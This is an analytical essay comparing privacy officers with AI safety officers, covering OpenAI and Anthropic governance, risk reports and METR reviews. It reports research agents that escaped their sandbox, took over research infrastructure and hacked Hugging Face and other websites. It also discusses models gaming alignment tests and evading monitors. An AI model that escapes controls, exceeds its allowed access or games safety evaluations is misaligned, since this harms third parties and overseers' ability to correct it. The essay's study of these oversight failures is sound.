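Companies also miss privacy breaches, sometimes for years, but those breaches have victims outside the company who may discover them, for instance when stolen data turns up for sale or a bank traces a run of fraud back to one shop. Hugging Face played that role in July. The events of May and June mostly took place inside OpenAI, and the public learned about them because OpenAI investigated them and published its findings after the attack. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited an employee's remark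 to *Time* magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Casar asked how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, and complained that the company's reply did not give a number.

Blumenthal's letter also describes a failure that OpenAI may have noticed but did not disclose. Outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew by June and cut off the agents' access. This is an inference, and Blumenthal has reason to stress the worst reading because he is promoting a bill to require independent audits. If the researchers are right, though, a developer can notice and fix a failure without having a clear duty to tell anyone.

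Once the Hugging Face attack became public, it led to the kind of pressure and changes that a privacy officer might see after a scandal. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that within three days others in the industry were pressing OpenAI to explain itself. Members of Congress followed. OpenAI stopped all work on the research model on 25 July. It later promised written rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test, and it says these changes went through its internal safety advisory group. But the publicity came about because Hugging Face's security staff were good enough to catch the intruder, and OpenAI's safety staff cannot rely on the next victim noticing.

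### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, does not think frontier developers can keep learning from their failures, as Yahoo did with privacy. He helped draft OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He resigned in autumn 2026. *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" on 3 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

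Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's central claims that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". Robinson cited the Hugging Face attack as an example.

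Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He thinks a single human mistake should never be enough to cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

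OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. Constantin notes some evidence that supports the reply: OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new model in its Astra series that same week, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure.

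Robinson's first claim is true almost by definition, since a company that learns from errors has to make some. The second claim is the important one, and it does not follow from the first, because failures need not get worse if safeguards improve as fast as the models do.

The Hugging Face attack is evidence that OpenAI's safeguards had not kept up with its agents. Staff blocked the routes they knew about, and within two days agents had found others. According to OpenAI's report, the research model had been in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so it may have learned where to look from that earlier failure. Still, events in one company's testing environment over one summer can't establish a trend.

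The nuclear comparison is weaker. Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 emergencies. If they fail independently, all three fail once in a million emergencies. If the same cause can defeat all three, the figure could be as bad as one in 100. A capable agent looking for a way around its controls could be such a cause because, unlike a reactor's pumps, it can try one safeguard after another and tell other agents what worked.

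Nuclear engineers also understand the physics of a reactor far better than anyone understands what a model will do, and Robinson warns that capabilities are advancing faster than alignment research. So other people may know how to run a careful organisation, but not how to build reliable safeguards for AI. Nuclear power and aviation also learned a great deal from accidents. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident led American nuclear operators to set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and airlines owe much of their safety to investigations of crashes and near misses.

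### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, which developers could only have prepared for by rehearsing. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and so argues that the best way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*). OpenAI initially withheld its GPT-2 language model over fears of misuse, which the post treats as more caution than the model warranted.

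Real users do things that no tester thinks of, and a gradual rollout gives schools, banks and governments time to adapt. A developer that kept its models secret for years might then release a far more capable one to people with no practice in handling it. Developers also don't learn which precautions they need by waiting.

OpenAI has some evidence that learning from failures works. In a separate post on long-running models, it describes pausing internal use of a new model after several incidents. Staff turned the failures they had observed into tests and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is OpenAI's account of its own methods, but the claim is plausible and fairly modest.

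The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so the attack was not really a failure of iterative deployment. This only partly defends OpenAI, because the company tested the model with fewer safeguards than its customers' products had, and the error still reached someone else's servers.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, has a different objection. Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025) reports his view that the 2025 post pushes OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A safety team would then have to prove a launch is dangerous, when it might be wiser to make the product team prove it's safe.

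Much of the disagreement is about whether milder failures will precede the worst ones, and whether anyone will act on them. If several smaller failures of the same kind come before a catastrophe, a company has a chance to prevent it through trial and error. The Hugging Face attack had forerunners in May, June and early July. OpenAI saw them and continued testing, which suggests that recognising a warning may be harder than getting one.

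### Thirty incidents a year, or one catastrophe

The stakes also affect what a safety officer can prove to executives. Suppose a privacy office has long seen about 30 incidents a year, and sees 15 in the year after a reform. If the reform had made no difference, 15 or fewer incidents would occur by chance in only about one year in 500, so the office can already show the board good evidence that the reform helped. A count of 15 fits any true rate from about 8 to 25 a year, so the office can't yet be sure that the rate has halved, but a few more years of figures will show whether it has.

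A safety team has no such figures for a catastrophe that has never happened. If its probability is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, a company would need 299 years without a catastrophe, because if p were 1%, the chance of a record that long would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Statisticians approximate this with the rule of three. After n trials without an event, the upper limit on its probability, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n, so a limit of 1% takes about 300 trials.

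Ten years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly probabilities above about 26%. Similarly, none of the 12 launches that Robinson worked on caused a catastrophe, but on that record alone the probability per launch could still have been as high as 22%. Hardly anybody thinks it was that high, but they base this on what the models could do, not on the clean record. These calculations also assume a constant risk, although each new model is usually more capable than the last.

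This puts safety officers at a disadvantage that privacy officers did not have. Suppose a safety officer asks for a delay because a launch carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and the chief executive launches anyway. Ninety-nine times in 100 there is no catastrophe, and the officer looks like an alarmist. After a few such episodes the officer will probably lose influence, even if the estimate was right every time. The chief executive can't prove that the launch was safe either, which is why Brundage's point about the burden of proof matters.

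Nuclear engineers partly solve this problem by estimating the risk of a meltdown from events that happen often enough to count, such as failures of pumps, valves and backup power. A safety team could count how often agents cross a boundary, how often monitoring catches them and how long staff take to stop them. Its estimate of catastrophic risk would be rougher than one for a reactor, because nobody yet knows every way a model could cause a catastrophe, but executives could see whether the numbers were improving. OpenAI's responders handled several such events before the attack on Hugging Face, but SB 53 and the AI Act would have required the company to report few of them, if any.

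## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the problem of measuring risk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer who carries out its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer's job includes judging risks that nobody can yet measure, and deciding jointly with the chief executive whether the evidence about a model's dangers is good enough to go ahead. Most of these duties would be familiar to a chief privacy officer, who would be used to having better evidence.

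### The officer's powers

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since 8 July gives the officer six duties. The officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work it requires gets enough resources, receives reports of violations, and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

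The biggest decisions concern the risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess how dangerous its models are and explain why it is going ahead with them. Anthropic's specialists draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The officer and the chief executive then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, and on any plans that depend on it. They approve the report before sending it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose part of its board.

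The officer and the chief executive must both approve, so a literal reading gives the officer a veto. But Anthropic does not explain what happens if they disagree, or who can appoint or remove the officer.

The officer can change the policy only if the chief executive agrees and the board approves after consulting the Trust. The Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers, and it can request a review that the officer does not want. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report.

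Anthropic does not name the Responsible Scaling Officer in its policy or state whom the officer reports to. In October 2024 it announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A data protection officer probably could not also serve as chief science officer. In *X-FAB Dresden*, the EU court was concerned that an officer might have to check decisions they had helped make, and a chief science officer helps decide which models to build.

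The arrangement also has an advantage, because a chief executive will find it hard to ignore a co-founder. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, and notes that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. Kaplan's security therefore comes more from being a founder than from the post. An outsider in the same job would have the same duties without that protection.

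Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. A complaint about the officer must also reach a board member. The board gets an update on all such reports every quarter. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk, but it can choose whether to tell the public. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone raising safety concerns in public.

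An update published in March added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something counts as a violation (Anthropic, 2026). AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that the procedure covers only the safety framework. Anyone reporting other misconduct, including other breaches of the law, has to use separate policies that Anthropic had not published when AIWI wrote.

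The table compares the post with the two kinds of protected privacy officer.

| | Facebook's privacy officers since 2019 | EU data protection officer | Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the post | FTC consent order, until about 2040 | Statute | Company policy, which the board can change |
| Removal | Only by a majority of an independent board committee | Not for doing the job | No stated protection |
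| Say over a launch | None specified | Advice only | Approval, jointly with the chief executive |
| Reporting | Quarterly report to the chief executive and an outside assessor | Directly to the highest level of management | No stated line; board and Trust receive decisions |
| Outside check | Assessor whom the FTC approves | Data protection authority | Yearly review of procedure; outside review of some risk reports |

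On paper, the Responsible Scaling Officer has more say over products than either kind of privacy officer but less job security. This arrangement may work for a founder, but it would be a bad one for an ordinary employee, because managers have more reason to remove someone who can block a launch than someone who can only advise against it.

### What each office can count

A privacy office can count breaches and the people they affected, customer complaints, and requests from people to see the data a company holds on them, which the GDPR normally requires the company to answer within a month. It can also count how many new products went through an impact assessment before launch. None of these figures measures privacy itself, and, as Waldman warned, a company can complete every assessment without protecting anyone. But an auditor can check the figures, and two auditors should get roughly the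 same numbers.

People find it harder to agree on the harm than on the numbers. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned 8,185 people whose files at the credit bureau TransUnion carried a misleading alert that their names might match a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period in question. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that only those 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm and could sue over the alerts, though the other 6,332 had the same alert in their files. The justices disagreed about who had been harmed, but nobody disputed how many files carried the alert or how many people's reports TransUnion had sent out.

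Some of a safety team's work, especially on safeguards, produces similar records. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, mentions an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. When Anthropic later discovered the gap, it raised its earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. A chief privacy officer who discovered that an access control had been off for eleven months would do much the same.

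Auditors can check procedures as well. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. An outsider can verify the delay, but it is harder for anyone to verify how much ability the weaker tests missed, and Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. The company now plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures, which will not assess whether its models are safe.

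For the most serious risks, the officer relies on capability tests, thresholds that define when a capability becomes dangerous, and written arguments that a model is safe. Test results can conflict. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares two results for an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. It was 1.5 points ahead on an overall capability index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. None of these results can be converted into a probability that something will go wrong.

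Tests can also miss rare behaviour. After the events at OpenAI, Anthropic searched its own records and found 141,006 cases in which models in an evaluation had unintended access to the internet. The models hacked real websites in three of those cases, or about one in 47,000. If that rate were typical, a test of 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of showing the behaviour at least once.

A deeper difficulty is that a model may behave well because it has learned what the tests reward. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have yet to agree on how to tell whether more capable AI systems would resist human control or try to take over. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. Chief privacy officers don't have this problem, because customers' data does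 not adapt to the audits that check how well it is protected.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. It is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026), and covers the company's models as of 15 July.

One section deals with misalignment, which roughly means that a model's internal reasoning is working towards something unethical, illegal or contrary to what Anthropic intends. The company's argument amounts to a formula:

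risk = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

For each kind of misalignment i, p is the probability that it exists, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic adds up the results for known misalignment, undetected severe misalignment that would show up across many situations, and undetected severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

As Mowshowitz observes, the formula is true by definition, so the result depends entirely on the estimates. The main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) express these estimates in words. For instance, unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

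Mowshowitz doubts the second of these estimates, because misalignment that got past the tests would probably get past the safeguards too. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that such misalignment exists, and that safeguards would stop 90% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1% of a full catastrophe. If the misalignment also gets past the safeguards, so that they stop only 20% of the harm, the expected harm is 0.8%, or eight times as high.

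Anthropic relies heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act without leaving signs that a monitor would catch. It acknowledges in the report's limitations that this claim could be wrong, and that many of its other claims would then fail too.

Anthropic thought its claims, taken together, supported a rating of "very low", the same as in its previous report. It chose "low" instead because it had become less certain of its evidence, which would be an unusual reason for a privacy office to change a rating.

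Anthropic also gave a low rating to the risk from automated research, in which AI speeds up AI development so much that new dangers arrive very quickly. According to a summary carried by the brokerage Webull, Claude by then wrote a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. The company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before, because models had begun to score so highly on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer register improvement.

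### METR's reviews

METR, the evaluation group that investigated OpenAI's agents, had reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments before. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned models at very low but not fully negligible, and Anthropic released METR's independent review alongside it. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR later issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

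In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument using only Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

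This agreement is awkward for a safety officer because limited capability is the one source of reassurance that the rest of the company is working to remove. The officer will therefore need a better argument for a later model, even if nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

On 5 November METR published two documents based on much wider access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. It also concluded that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

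The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

METR acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. By contrast, two auditors reviewing a company's breach records might argue over borderline cases, but they would usually agree on whether the number of breaches had doubled.

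### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or Anthropic might "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate, provided automation plausibly explains much of the change and further acceleration seems likely.

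The policy includes a worked example of what doubling means. Suppose a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, for a ninefold increase in effective scale. A year at double the rate brings two years' worth of progress, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The difference would be obvious after a year. After three months, though, the increase would be about 1.7 times at the normal rate and 3 times at the doubled rate, and Anthropic would have to tell them apart using tests that are becoming too easy for its models. Waiting the full year would make the answer clearer but defeat the purpose of an early warning. It is therefore reasonable for expectations to count toward the threshold, even though nobody can audit an expectation as they can a log.

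Anthropic has also had trouble deciding where the threshold lies. In February, under an older version of the policy, it wrote that ruling out that a similar threshold had been met required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the new definition in April and again on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

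Mowshowitz expects developers to change or otherwise get around a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. A chief privacy officer can't do this, because the legislature decides what counts as a breach. But in its next decision, announced on 10 November in an amendment to its prospectus, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models.

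Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the system card (the published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier. Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

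Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. It is unclear whether that duty applies if the company has met the threshold but none of its models has. The officer, who is responsible for interpreting the policy, has to resolve that question.

Commercial pressure could also bias such a forecast in either direction. An officer who wants to avoid extra precautions has a reason to forecast slow progress. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of Anthropic's business plan. On that reading, a forecast of progress fast enough to trigger a safety threshold is also good news for investors.

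Privacy officers make forecasts too. An impact assessment is a prediction about a product nobody has used yet, and the officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed gained influence by anticipating what regulators and the public would soon find unacceptable. Within a few years, an FTC case or a newspaper story would often show whether they had been right, and those who had been right could say so in the next argument. The pace of progress in 2027 will give Anthropic's officer similar feedback on the November forecast. But the officer will get almost no feedback on a rating of "low" for catastrophic risk, because a few years without a catastrophe prove little.

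### Are privacy audits any more open?

Chief privacy officers may have better records, but outsiders rarely see them. Assessments under FTC orders go to the agency, and the public usually gets a redacted copy or nothing. These assessments can also be wrong. The accounting firm PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls were effective for the two years ending in February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had its users' data.

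Anthropic, by comparison, publishes a lot that reflects badly on it. In the August report it disclosed that it had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of these reports but now thinks they are valuable, provided Anthropic is not leaving out the worst. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version and could object if the public one were misleading.

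Outside access has also grown. Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese news site *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*, reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, and few privacy offices have given critics access on such terms.

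Anthropic's control over these arrangements is their weakness. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review under older terms that let the company veto it, though Anthropic removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. For the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

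Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. These ties do not seem to have made METR's reviews lenient, but the criticism about authority is harder to answer, because the FTC has to approve Facebook's assessor and Facebook cannot end the assessments when it dislikes the results.

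No rule obliged Anthropic to act when METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. But an earlier amendment to the prospectus had stated that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, so it is hard to know how much METR's criticism contributed to the announcement.

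## Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite and the pressure of competition

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could appeal to the company's public promise to pause if it could not make the risks of its next model acceptable. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 24 February, dropped that promise. Anthropic's main reason was that rivals might continue while it paused, an argument that privacy officers seldom had to answer.

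### What version 3.0 changed

The original policy, from September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with sets of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it reached the next level before the matching safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe until it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

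The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, a year later, had a broader exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards while pressing the American government to act. But this exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding.

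Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap is widest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a leading state's hackers could not steal or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the risk that the model causes a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment, attack its own safeguards and publish what it finds. It aspires to promote the industry-wide recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

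Anthropic kept the protections it already had, such as the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, but gave up promises about future models. For instance, its promise of security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

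Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It says that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that the promise to pause was a mistake from the start. He doesn't believe any frontier developer would pause for long on its own because of a policy like this, and he thinks the promise did harm in the meantime.

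The security requirements harmed the risk assessments. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the required security ready by then without stopping development, possibly for years. Concluding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Such severe consequences may also have made it harder for the Responsible Scaling Officer to judge freely.

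Karnofsky also thinks a company that paused alone would persuade nobody. There is a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company that stopped work in the grey zone would mostly look as if it was raising a false alarm.

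His account of what worked is more useful for the comparison with privacy. Making Claude hard to trick into helping with weapons required work from many departments. Engineers had to build filters into the products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff handled requests for exemptions and complaints from customers whom the filters had wrongly blocked. The Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company and met regularly with many of these departments. When someone proposed weakening a protection, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

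This is close to how the privacy officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study worked. Karnofsky credits most of the effect to a public goal that leadership supported and the embarrassment of missing it, and much less to the threat of a pause. He is not a neutral source, since he advised the officer, designed the new policy, and is married to an Anthropic co-founder.

### The critics

Many of the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong were angry. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees explaining on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast when he passed the sirens. Another said the change broke "a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports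 that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any AI company's safety commitments.

Williams and Freund were also unhappy with the change at first but came to accept it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still regret losing the promise to pause, because breaking it would have brought public and perhaps regulatory scrutiny, and keeping it would have credibly signaled danger. A risk report in which the company admits that the risk is too high but justifies a launch anyway will not have the same effect.

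They suggest that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. These commitments would cost little, would not depend on rivals, and would strengthen the safety officer in ways that a privacy officer would recognise.

The most worrying criticism for the officer is that Anthropic can rewrite any commitment it has made to itself. The officer helps propose such changes, so presumably agreed to give up the promise. Facebook's privacy officers could not have agreed to drop Facebook's duties, because the FTC imposed them.

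### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated research. In the first, it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Separately, it will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if doing so costs no more, but this doesn't require it to delay anything.

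These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. It now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises do not cover, a statement that an officer can cite in a meeting but can't enforce.

The promises may already matter, since Anthropic announced in November that it had met the automated research threshold. To apply the promises, the officer needs strong evidence about what competitors' unreleased models can do and how well competitors protect those models. A privacy officer could do the job without knowing anything about a competitor's databases.

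The policy also allows arguments about marginal risk, the risk one company adds beyond what its rivals already create. Anthropic must be open about models it thinks pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it believes its own contribution is small. If it judges that industry-wide risk is high and defends going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how much the comparison affected the decision. The report must also set out the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

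When marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. This should help an officer who disagrees with the chief executive, because it takes the dispute to people outside management. But the officer may have to decide whether the role is major, perhaps while the chief executive argues that it is minor.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework included a similar allowance. If another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. To do so, it had to confirm the rival's release, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI can revise its framework, as Anthropic did, so the 2025 terms may no longer apply.

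The conditions are sensible, but they still allow safety standards to decline gradually. Being safer than a rival with almost no safeguards is a low standard. Several developers could also each lower their requirements a little, correctly judging that their own change adds hardly any risk, even though the changes together add a lot.

### How much one veto can achieve

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers A and B are each about to launch a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A's safety officer can hold A's model back until better safeguards cut that chance to 0.5%. How much the delay helps depends on how a catastrophe would happen.

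If each model could cause an accident independently, the total risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.98), or about 4%, when neither A nor B delays. It is 1 − (0.995 × 0.98), or about 2.5%, when only A delays, and about 1% if a rule makes both delay. A's officer removes about 1.5 percentage points of risk whether or not B delays, so B's carelessness raises the total risk but does not reduce the benefit of A's caution.

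But if the danger is misuse by a terrorist who will use whichever model has weaker safeguards, the risk is 2% as long as either model lacks the better safeguards, so A's officer cannot reduce it alone. If both developers delay, the risk drops to 0.5%.

A's delay can also change what B does. Suppose B wins A's customers and rushes its next model to stay ahead, so B's risk rises from 2% to 3.5%. The total risk is then about 4%, the same as if A had not delayed.

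| Invented example: total risk of catastrophe | Neither delays | Only A delays | Both delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Misuse of the weaker model | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Independent accidents, but B hurries while A waits | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |

With more developers, one officer has less effect on the total risk. If five developers each pose a 2% risk of an independent accident, the total risk is about 9.6%, and one officer can lower it only to about 8.2% by delaying. If all five delay, it falls to about 2.5%.

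Anthropic's case for dropping the promise to pause holds only if the real situation resembles the last row of the table. In this example, A's delay helps unless B's risk rises by at least three-quarters, and it does harm only if B's risk rises by more than that. Nobody has measured how rivals would respond to a real pause. They might hurry, but they might also take the warning seriously, as Williams and Freund hoped.

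The example also suggests that competition is a poor excuse for some kinds of carelessness. OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face by stopping its test at the June alert, whatever Google or Anthropic did. Briefly halting a test also does much less commercial harm than launching late. Competition is a much stronger excuse when the risk is misuse, because a determined attacker can switch to a rival's model.

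### Did privacy officers have it easier?

A hospital that encrypts its records protects its patients even if another hospital leaves its records on a public server. Most privacy work likewise benefits the company's own customers or staff, so a privacy officer can make improvements without first persuading the whole industry.

A careful company protects the records it holds, but not always the people those records describe. Because people reuse passwords, a thief who steals them from a poorly secured website can try them on other sites, including well-secured ones. Data brokers may also sell the same details that a bank has locked away.

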